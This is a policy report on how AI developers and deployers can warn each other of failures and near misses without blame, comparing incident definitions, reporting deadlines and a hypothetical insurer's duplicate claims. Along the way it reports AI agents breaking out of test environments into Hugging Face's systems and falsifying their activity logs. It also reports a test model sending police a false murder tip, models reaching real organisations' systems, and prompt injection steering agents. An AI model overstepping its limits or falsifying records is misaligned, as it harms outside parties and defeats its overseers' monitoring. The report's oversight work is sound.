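# Early warning of AI failures and near misses between developers and deployers, without blame

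## Why developers and deployers need each other's warnings

Companies that build AI models mostly do not run the businesses that use them. A *developer* is the organisation that trains or supplies an AI model or system; the European Union's AI Act calls it a "provider". A *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its own products or operations, such as a bank whose chatbot answers customers. When the system fails, or nearly fails, each holds evidence the other lacks. An *early warning* is a notice that one gives the other before anyone knows the cause, who is at fault or the full extent of the problem, so that the other can act.

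Two parties matter besides developers and deployers. An *outside evaluator* is an independent organisation that tests a model or its safeguards, often at the developer's request. An *affected third party* is a person or organisation that is harmed by a failure but has no contract with the developer or deployer.

A few legal and technical arrangements affect what developers and deployers tell each other. A contract sets out what they owe each other, including whether the developer must announce changes to the model. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm, and it can extend to people outside the contract. A regulator is a public body that can demand reports, order changes and impose penalties. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and news from the other firm can invalidate a step in that argument.

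Since September 2026, US federal documents have used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean what others call AI. An executive order required the change, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### What each party can see

A developer knows when it changed a model, what its internal tests showed before and after, and what customers in many industries complain about. It may also have records of the model's inputs and outputs, as far as contracts and privacy rules let it see them. It does not see what happened after the model produced its output. If an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks through software tools with little supervision) issues a command to pay an invoice, the developer may have the command on file, but only the deployer's books show whether the money moved and whether the invoice was genuine. In TechRadar's *NIST published the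 script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga bases his advice to deployers on this division, saying that a laboratory's view stops at an agent's words and tool calls, and that the results are visible only to the company whose systems the agent used. A security vendor has a commercial interest in deployers' monitoring, but the invoice example shows the same division.

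Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that signs of an incident are scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and the applications built on a model, and that no single actor can see them all. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of those people may have been the providers' own engineers, so customers reported at most that share. Even so, a developer that relies only on its own automated monitors will miss many incidents.

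Some AI failures go undetected by both the developer and the deployer. Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, gave the example of silent drift in a model's behaviour in an abstract for a May 2026 workshop, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems*, an earlier NIST report on monitoring deployed AI listed related problems: performance that degrades too slowly to notice, logs spread over many systems, and few ways to share information about incidents.

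Developers do not always understand why a change to a model alters its behaviour. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 flattered its users. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem in combination. A developer in that position needs examples from real use, which deployers have.

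An outside evaluator sees how a model behaves in tests but rarely in live use. The evaluator can also contribute to a failure. The Mitiga co-founder writes that some of Anthropic's test machines had live internet access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner. The two might have caught this kind of misunderstanding with a short notice to each other.

An affected third party often sees only the harm and may not know which model was involved or whom to call. Some harms are too diffuse for the developer or deployer to detect, and Sidhu and colleagues note that detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected. According to TechRadar's count, four AI laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and about half of these reached an outside party. In October,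 NIST, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, advised organisations that train or evaluate agents to open channels for reports from such parties, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

### An insurer and 40 duplicate claims

A hypothetical insurer runs an agent that reads claims, checks them and approves payment. The agent uses a developer's model and follows a prompt (standing written instructions) that the insurer wrote. The developer updates the model without announcing it, and soon afterwards the agent starts approving duplicate claims for losses the insurer has already settled. A clerk who reviews approvals notices and stops 40 duplicates before payment. As far as the insurer knows, she caught them all. The insurer suspects its own prompt. Meanwhile, the developer has had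 two similar complaints from other customers.

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how people trained and built the agent, including its system prompt. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent works with. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent handles the task, such as overlooking a record it had, and usually result from system or contextual factors. To tell these apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools, but these records are split between the developer and the deployer.

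| Possible cause | What would test it | Who holds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The prompt is unclear about what counts as a duplicate | The prompt and its history of edits | Insurer |
| The lookup of past claims fails, so the agent has nothing to compare | Tool logs | Insurer |
| The update changed how the model reads claim records | Update notes, internal tests, other customers' complaints | Developer |
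| The prompt worked only with the old model | The same claims, under the same prompt, on both versions | Insurer has the claims and prompt; developer has the old version |

In the last of these cases, the prompt was always slightly ambiguous, and the old model happened to interpret it as the insurer intended, but the new one does not. Both firms can inspect their own side, find nothing wrong and close the file. To find the cause, someone has to run each of the 40 claims many times on both the old and new versions of the model, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at the NIST workshop raised this variability as an obstacle to reconstructing incidents. The developer may be the only one that still has the old version.

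The insurer still has good reasons to keep quiet. It has lost no money, and the easiest response is to edit the prompt and carry on. If it writes "we think our prompt may be at fault", the developer could use that as an admission if the two firms later dispute who pays for something worse. The evidence is in claim files full of customers' personal data, which the insurer cannot simply forward. It may also believe that the developer would owe it nothing anyway. The industry people interviewed for IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) mostly expected the company using the AI to be held responsible, and one warned that vendors may write indemnities (promises that the customer will bear certain losses) into their contracts. These were not lawyers' opinions, and the interviewee who gave that warning said he was not a lawyer, but a manager deciding whether to send an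 email tends to act on much the same impression.

The developer has different reasons for not sending a warning. Two complaints from a large customer base may well be the result of bad prompts. A notice to every customer would alarm many who have no problem, and staff would have to spend time answering replies. It would also reveal that the developer had changed the product without telling anyone, and any customer inclined to sue could use the notice as evidence. The developer may owe the two complainants confidentiality. It may also worry that an informal notice will start the clock on a legal deadline. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by the AI industry, told the NIST workshop to avoid information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations, in slides titled *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

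Without a warning, the insurer does not know that there was an update, so it cannot tell from what date to recheck its payments. If the clerk reviews only some approvals, duplicate payments may already have gone out. The insurer rewrites a prompt that may not be the cause, and the next update can undo the repair. Nobody has told the clerk that she is now the main safeguard against an error that has become much more common.

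The developer loses 40 worked cases with the right answers, from a customer that can say roughly when the trouble began. This is the best evidence it could get. Together with the two earlier complaints, these cases would turn a suspicion into a pattern the developer could test. Without them, the developer goes on supplying the updated model to firms that may have no clerk. If one of those firms pays out heavily and sues, the developer's files will show that it had already received the two complaints.

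Much of the benefit of a warning goes to the developer's other customers and the people they serve, while the burden falls on the sender. Firms that weigh only their own interest will therefore probably send too few. Still, not every oddity deserves a warning. Deployers often make mistakes in their own prompts, and a developer notified of each one would have trouble finding the few notices that mattered. Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem with automated monitors, whose alerts people must sort and check by hand.

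### What NIST's workshop found about responsibilities

It is unsettled who should do what in such a case, and the US government has acknowledged this. On 14 May 2026, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, prompted by the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. More than 400 people attended from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. NIST published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. Its announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying coordination and responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as future work.

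ExecutiveGov reports that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may hold the technical records, the model documentation and the ability to make a fix, and that the procurement channels used to buy a system may limit the customer's access to information during an incident. If the insurer had bought its agent through a reseller, its first call would go to a firm that had neither the logs nor the old model. Participants wanted contracts to include notification clauses, audit rights and commitments to keep evidence, along with clear lines of communication between the companies involved.

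MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. For an insurer, that information is its customers' medical and financial history.

IR 8621 gathers the views of workshop participants. It does not measure how often unclear responsibilities delayed a repair, and it assigns no duties. Its next steps also fit attacks on AI better than malfunctions. The opening slides, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), separated incidents in which somebody compromises an AI system from those in which the system's use or failure causes harm. The insurer's case is a malfunction, since nobody attacked it. NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and only a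 "possible" second part on misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk notes that the road map has no deadlines.

Deployers were poorly represented where responsibilities were discussed. The panel on roles and responsibilities, as NIST lists it, had members from Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models), NIST itself, the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Partnership on AI. None came from a company like the insurer, though such companies may well have been in the audience. The Frontier Model Forum's slides define information sharing as an exchange among frontier developers, researchers, governments and civil society, which leaves out the customers. The slides treat formal reporting as a separate activity that runs one way, from industry to an authority, so neither description covers a warning from an insurer to its model supplier.

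### Near-miss reporting for AI, 2021 to 2026

A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but could foreseeably have done so, and the idea of collecting such events for AI is older than any official interest in it. When Sean McGregor described the AI Incident Database in 2021, his definition included cases where AI systems "very nearly" caused harm, but the database could hold only cases that had been made public. Shrishak (2023), in *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that catalogues that depend on the news media record failures after the harm, so developers, designers and deployers should have incentives to report the failures they stopped in time. He proposed aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting as a guide. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, limited its 2024 definition of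 an AI incident to actual harm, while Dixon and Frase's 2025 proposal for mandatory reporting also covered near misses. In May 2026 Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told a NIST workshop that incident records still relied on second-hand accounts and recommended confidential submission systems, according to her abstract in NIST's programme. That summer, Sidhu and colleagues found that AI had no widely adopted system for tracking near misses. In October NIST and its partner agencies officially defined a near miss for agents that depart from their operators' instructions, and asked organisations to share such events voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but added that the practices "may also apply" to deployers.

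## Incident, near miss and hazard: what should trigger a warning

An *incident* is, broadly, an event in which an AI system's behaviour caused harm or broke a limit set for it. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to an incident but has not yet done so. At the hypothetical insurer, the duplicate approvals that the clerk stopped were near misses. If an ambiguous prompt caused them, that prompt had been a hazard for as long as the agent had used it. Official definitions of these terms differ because their writers had different purposes. If two firms copy one into a contract, it may not require a warning in the cases where they most need one.

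### What the official definitions cover

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to report a "serious incident" to the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the term. The OECD's definitions carry no duty to report. Perset and Aranda (2024) drafted them in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* for a public monitor of AI failures and a common reporting framework. California's SB 53, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, binds developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary advice.

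| Term | What counts | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incident (AI Act) | An incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Near misses, hazards and lesser harm |
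| AI incident (OECD) | An event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly leads to harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment | Anything that has not yet done harm |
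| AI hazard (OECD) | The same kinds of event or circumstance, where they "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident | The difference between a near miss and a standing danger |
| Critical safety incident (SB 53) | (1) Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury; (2) harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; (3) deaths or injuries that follow when people lose control of such a model; (4) deception by the model, aimed at its own developer, to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Most harm to property, and nearly all near misses |
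| Control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | One or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures with which the operator defines the task's scope or ensures human oversight | Errors within the task, and actions directed by an attacker |
| Control near-miss (NIST, NSA and CISA) | An occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so" | The same |

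The AI Act does not define a plain "incident". The Commission's draft interprets the term broadly, giving misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions. Whether one is serious then depends on its consequences. Harm to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. That test suits a broken machine better than money paid out by mistake. Breaches of fundamental rights must be significant and large in scale to count as serious. The draft also excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors, so a developer and a deployer could disagree about whose error it was before either reported anything.

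Perset and Aranda set no minimum for harm. They count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, and they allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one. Their hazard category includes near misses, so a stopped payment and a prompt that nobody has yet used can carry the same label, even though the stopped payment is much better evidence that the failure happens in practice.

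California's SB 53 sets the highest bar. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an unsupervised cyberattack. The law's whistleblower provisions, reproduced by FindLaw, define a critical safety incident slightly more widely than its reporting duty does, because they include a theft of model weights that damages only property. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same reporting definition as California.

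NIST, NSA and CISA count a broken limit as a control incident even if it causes no harm, provided the agent acted "uninstructed", meaning that neither its operator nor an adversarial source directed the action. They treat the action as instructed if the agent obeyed commands that an attacker hid in a document, or if someone deliberately planted a backdoor in the model. They exclude these cases because the AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, while in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target.

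That distinction makes sense for laboratories studying how agents depart from their orders, but it works badly between a developer and a deployer. If an agent obeys a hidden command to pay a false invoice, the deployer loses money and the developer needs to know how easily outsiders can steer its model. When the deployer first notices the payment, it may be unclear to both firms whether an attacker was involved. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. Firms that adopt them should delete the exclusion from the clause that triggers a warning, and leave the question of who directed the agent to the investigation.

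### Five hard cases

| Case | AI Act | OECD | SB 53 | Key practices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The insurer's 40 stopped payments | Not reportable | Hazard | Not reportable | Near miss at most |
| A drop in quality that harms no one | Malfunction, not reportable | Hazard if harm is plausible | Not reportable | Not covered |
| A prompt injection that a filter blocks | Not reportable | Hazard | Not reportable | Excluded |
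| An agent acts outside its test environment and damages nothing | Not reportable | Hazard if harm is plausible | Reportable only if all the conditions on deception hold | Control incident, if significant |
| The Hugging Face breach | Outside the duty for high-risk systems | Incident | Below the threshold, according to state officials | Control incident |

The insurer would probably not have to report to European authorities under the AI Act even if the duplicates had gone out. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial firms report major technology failures under a separate EU law, and their AI systems trigger a further report under the AI Act only when fundamental rights are at stake. An agent that refused claims from people with certain surnames could require that further report. The American definition also fits the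 insurer's case poorly. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident, but the insurer's agent arguably made its mistakes within the job it was given.

To illustrate the drop in quality, suppose a tool that sorts customer emails used to be right 96% of the time and is now right 91% of the time, with staff correcting the rest. If the developer's technical documentation promised more than 91%, this would count as a malfunction under the Commission's draft. Nobody has to report it. Yet the cause could be the same update that disrupted the insurer's agent, and here it can be seen where mistakes do little harm.

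A prompt injection is text planted in something an AI system reads to give the system new instructions. When a filter blocks one, that shows the filter works on that attack, and it could also be the hundredth attempt that day. None of the four texts distinguishes a routine block from one where the attack had already passed every safeguard except the last.

The definitions differ most on cases where an agent acts outside its test environment without doing damage. NIST, NSA and CISA would call this a control incident, whether or not it affects an outside party. California would require the developer to report it only if the model had deceived the developer and the event met the other conditions of the fourth category.

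In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had gone beyond their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to the tests, KQED reported. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. In California, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

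Arnold and Llerena, writing soon after the disclosure, tested the breach against the statute and reached a less certain answer. Three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth has several conditions that must all be met. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish their task. The condition about evaluations was arguably met, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company. A material increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to show, because nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited. Mission Local reports that an outside investigation has since found that the agents falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes deception easier to argue but does not settle whether the catastrophic risk condition was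 met. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face case supports the second recommendation more clearly than the first. If legislators defined a near miss as an event that almost became a critical safety incident, a developer could still argue that the breach fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Adding near misses to a law with such a high threshold may therefore catch less than GovAI hopes. Starting from whether a limit was broken, as NIST and its partner agencies do, would catch the breach.

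Whether warnings should be mandatory is a separate question from what should trigger them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting in nine American industries and found that mandatory systems generally cover severe harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary.

### Why firms should warn each other sooner than they tell a regulator

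The Commission defends its high threshold on the grounds that, without it, authorities would receive reports that require no action from them. That is sensible for a regulator, but the same test gives a much lower threshold for warning a supplier or customer. A regulator can do little about 40 payments that a clerk has already stopped, but the developer can look for similar complaints, rerun the claims on the old version of the model and put that version back into service.

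Neither the developer nor the deployer can judge an event's seriousness alone, since each sees only part of it. Arnold and Llerena raise a related objection to SB 53. They argue that a company often cannot know whether an event involved deception or raised catastrophic risk until someone has gathered the information that a report is supposed to produce. They would instead base the duty to report on how much an event is likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, with unexpected events and safety failures as candidates. Between two firms, the equivalent test is whether the news could change what the other firm does or believes about the system.

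People who have a problem with a product tend to tell whoever sold it to them. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a faulty product had reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. Consumer goods are only a rough comparison, but a bank's customers will likewise complain to the bank about its chatbot, since few of them will know whose model it uses. Unless the bank passes these complaints on, the developer may never hear of them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) describe an extreme version of this problem, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download and run, and then can't see what happens next. They therefore want incident reporting to cover the whole deployment supply chain.

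The main objection to a low trigger is noise. Suppose a developer has 5,000 business customers and each sends one notice a week, or 260,000 notices a year in total. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 65,000 hours, the full-time work of about 36 people. If one notice in 500 points to a fault in the model, only 520 of them would be useful. Deployers face the same problem when a developer announces every small change, because their staff will soon stop reading the announcements. Wei and Heim warn that a threshold set too low can overwhelm a reporting system, and that product complaints can crowd out safety problems.

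Vague wording leads companies to report too little. Wei and Heim describe how American car makers, faced with unclear rules on which documents about safety defects they had to hand over, denied that the problems were safety-related. One car maker later recalled cars for the same fault. In another example, some state laws exempted encrypted data from breach notification rules, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. A contract should therefore tie its trigger to facts that staff can observe, such as a payment stopped by hand or an action outside the permitted tools, rather than to a word like "material", which lets each side decide that its own problem does not qualify.

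### The claim of 300 near misses to one accident

Supporters of near-miss reporting often say that near misses outnumber accidents by about 300 to 1. Wei and Heim cite a 2001 estimate of "up to 300 times" in their paper on AI. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* traces the number to Herbert Heinrich, who concluded in 1931, from work with around 1,500 organisations, that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Those 300 accidents damaged equipment or materials without hurting anyone, so they were not near misses. Perset and Aranda would class most of them as incidents, since harm to property counts. Other versions of Heinrich's triangle, which shows these ratios, add near misses as a larger layer underneath.

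Heinrich's ratio has had critics for decades. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports that Fred Manuele, in a 2002 book on Heinrich, observed that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions without explanation and that his original files are missing. Without those files, nobody can check the count. The same article reports that Heinrich attributed 88% of accidents to the unsafe acts of persons and only 10% to unsafe machines, so his work is an awkward basis for reporting without blame.

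There is better evidence for a weaker claim, that minor events can help predict major ones even if no fixed ratio connects them. In ISHN's *The safety triangle*, Patrick Yorio, a statistician at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, describes a study he led which found that less severe events in a mine can help predict a later death in the same mine.

The ratio also depends on what one counts as an accident. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18% did minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Harmless incidents outnumbered harmful ones by about 4.5 to 1, and seriously harmful ones by more than 80 to 1. Both ratios cover only reported incidents, and staff may report minor incidents less often than serious ones.

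None of these figures comes from AI. Wei and Heim say only that near misses may be similarly valuable for learning if AI failures occur in proportions like those of other industries, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. One faulty update can produce the same error at hundreds of deployers in an afternoon. A filter may block thousands of identical attacks in a day, which would inflate the ratio without teaching anyone anything. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether repeated occurrences of one failure count as one incident or many, and how to count harm spread over many deployments of one model. Depending on the answer, the insurer has 40 near misses or one, which changes any ratio by a factor of 40.

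The case for collecting near misses does not depend on the number. A scheme that collects reports only after harm misses every earlier warning, and the mining study suggests that such warnings can be informative about the place where they occur. For AI, the equivalent of a mine may be all the firms that use the same version of a model for a similar task, though nobody has shown this as Yorio's team did for mines.

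### A trigger in three tiers

A low trigger is workable if most of what it catches does not need immediate attention. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set clear criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, but leave the scores themselves to future work, so firms have no official scale to use. Firms can sort many problems by urgency with two questions. Could the problem cause harm, at either firm or at another customer, before the next scheduled exchange of reports? And could the other firm act on it now, or does it hold information that would show whether the problem is urgent?

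| Tier | When it applies | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell now | The system has harmed someone, or an agent has acted outside its limits; or the answer to both questions is yes | The 40 stopped payments; the agent outside its test environment; the Hugging Face breach |
| Tell in a periodic batch | The other firm could learn something, but waiting is unlikely to cause harm | The drop in quality |
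| Log only | A safeguard worked as intended against a known problem, and neither firm would change anything | The blocked prompt injection |

The insurer should tell the developer now, in one notice covering all 40 payments. No money has been lost, but the cause is unknown, the errors continue and only one clerk is preventing a loss. The developer could leave one complaint about duplicate claims for the batch, but after two complaints about the same function since an update, it should tell customers who use the model for similar work, including the insurer, that the update may be responsible. It need not tell its other customers.

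The email tool belongs in the monthly or quarterly batch because staff are correcting its mistakes with little effort. It should move up a tier if the drop in accuracy began on the date of an update, or if the same model also does work that nobody checks. Matias and Zhang argue that regulators should judge risk by an AI system's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works, instead of by the computing power used in training. Those features are also useful for choosing a tier. A five-point fall in accuracy matters more in an agent that can spend money than in one that drafts replies for staff to approve.

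The deployer can log blocked injections of a familiar type and send the developer a monthly count. It should tell the developer immediately if the attack was new, or if it got past the developer's safeguards and only the deployer's last filter stopped it, because other customers may not have that filter. It should also notify the developer if the count rises suddenly. A firm that discards these records to save storage can't detect such a rise.

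When an agent acts outside its test environment, the developer should immediately tell any outside evaluator and whoever runs the systems the agent reached, even if the developer has found no damage. They may have records that the developer lacks, and they can better judge whether there was damage. Deployers who use the same model with similar access to tools also need immediate notice. If the model is unreleased, the lesson can go into the next batch of notices to deployers.

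The Hugging Face breach calls for immediate notice under any reading, but the version of the rule that covers only the developer and deployer does not apply to it. Hugging Face was an affected third party and discovered the breach before it knew whose agents were responsible. A developer's internal rule should therefore require notice to anyone the developer has harmed or may have harmed, whether or not they have a contract with it.

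Immediate notices have to be short if staff are to send them on thin evidence. What they should contain is not settled. Sidhu and colleagues compare three reporting frameworks and find that the European Commission asks for the product's identity and software version, while the OECD focuses more on how people were using the system and how autonomously it acted. A proposal by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, asks for much fuller technical documents. The Commission asks only for a likely cause at first and for the definitive one in the final report, whereas the other two try to classify causes from the start. The "end date" on the Commission's form is also ambiguous, since it could mean the day of the repair or the day the harm stopped. Sidhu and colleagues leave open what purposes reports should serve, what reporters should supply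 at each stage, and how far forms should rely on fixed categories instead of free text.

A first notice between two firms only needs to let the recipient find the event in its own records and decide whether to act. The insurer could send the model version, the date of the first duplicate approval (marked as known, estimated or unknown), the number of cases, one example with personal details removed, and a note that a clerk is currently catching the errors. It should leave the cause blank.

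## How soon a warning is due, and how soon it has come

On 18 July 2026, an AI model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. A company can be slow to detect an incident and quick to report it, or the reverse, but most reporting laws set a deadline only for reporting.

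### Five moments

| Moment | What happens | The Philadelphia tip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occurrence | The system does the wrong thing | 18 July |
| Detection | A person or a monitor first notices a sign of it | 28 September |
| Awareness | The organisation knows enough, or should know enough, for a reporting deadline to start | 28 September, unless Anthropic should have known earlier |
| Notice to the counterpart or affected party | The organisation tells the other firm, or whoever the failure touched | 7 October |
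| Notice to the public | Anyone can learn of it | 9 October |

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* gives Anthropic's own account of how Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a police website. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The company took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator read it, and the department would probably never have found out by itself.

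Detection can come well before awareness. Suppose the insurer's clerk stops one duplicate payment on a Monday and assumes a customer filed twice. By Friday she has stopped a dozen and tells her manager, who asks the IT department to look at the prompt. The insurer's lawyer would date the company's awareness to Friday or later, while the developer's lawyer would probably date it to Monday.

Unread records make it harder to say when a warning was due. Three Anthropic models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests, the earliest in April 2026, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. Anthropic disclosed this at the end of July. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a company involved in the tests, had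 seen anomalous activity before 23 July. It also asked whether anyone had collected the network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. If the logs contained the evidence in April and nobody was responsible for reading them, Anthropic did not know, but it arguably should have.

The moments can also come in a different order. In the Hugging Face breach, the public was notified on 16 July, before the developer became aware.

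### Why a deadline that starts at awareness gives firms a reason not to look

Suppose two developers have the same failure on 1 March, and the law requires each of them to report it within 15 days of learning of it. One reviews its logs every week, finds the failure on 7 March and must report by 22 March. The other reviews its logs every 90 days, finds the failure on 30 May and must report by 14 June. Both obey the law. If the second developer deletes its logs after 60 days, it may find nothing and never have to report.

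The longest delay such a rule allows is the gap between reviews plus the reporting deadline, which is 22 days for the weekly reviewer and 105 for the quarterly one. Shortening the deadline to 48 hours would cut both figures by 13 days. The quarterly reviewer could cut its own by 45 days by reviewing twice as often, but the law in this example gives it no reason to, since earlier detection would only bring forward the cost of reporting and the bad publicity.

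A company can therefore respond very quickly once it learns of a problem, and the problem may still have been open for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. Anthropic closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the contractors' route had been open for several weeks.

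Some deadlines start even later than when a company becomes aware of an incident. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, according to a guide to American disclosure rules by the broadcaster CNA. The SEC also tells companies not to delay this determination unreasonably, but it doesn't set a specific time limit for making it.

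The usual remedy is to treat an organisation as having known what it should have known. European data-protection authorities treat a company as aware of a data breach once it is reasonably certain that one has happened, but the company must also have measures in place to find breaches promptly. Under this approach, a careful firm with detailed logs could end up worse off in court than a careless one with hardly any, because there is more that it should have known. Minimum periods for keeping logs reduce the careless firm's advantage, and the AI Act sets one of six months for high-risk systems.

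Two firms can avoid much of the argument about who ought to have known what by agreeing how often each will check for problems. If the insurer checks a sample of its agent's approvals every week and promises to report anything odd within two days, the developer should hear of any error the sample catches no more than nine days after it happens.

### What the rules require

The comparison below includes two European laws that are not about AI. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, and a "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026.

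The EU has postponed some of the reporting duties in its AI Act, though a summary of those duties in the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna does not mention this. The AI omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 26, on deployers, is among the postponed provisions. Article 73, on reports to authorities, is in a different chapter, but it applies only to developers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect before those dates.

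SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, is a draft proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies. Nvidia announced the coalition in July 2026, days after the Hugging Face breach. This report takes SAFE's terms from Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and from Cybersecurity Dive. The federal key practices are the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October.

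| Regime | Who tells whom | Between firms? | Trigger | Clock | Later stages | Protection for the reporter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer tells the developer first, then the importer or distributor and the authority | Yes, and to the regulator | Serious incident, or a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Immediately for an incident; "without undue delay" for a risk | None set | None stated |
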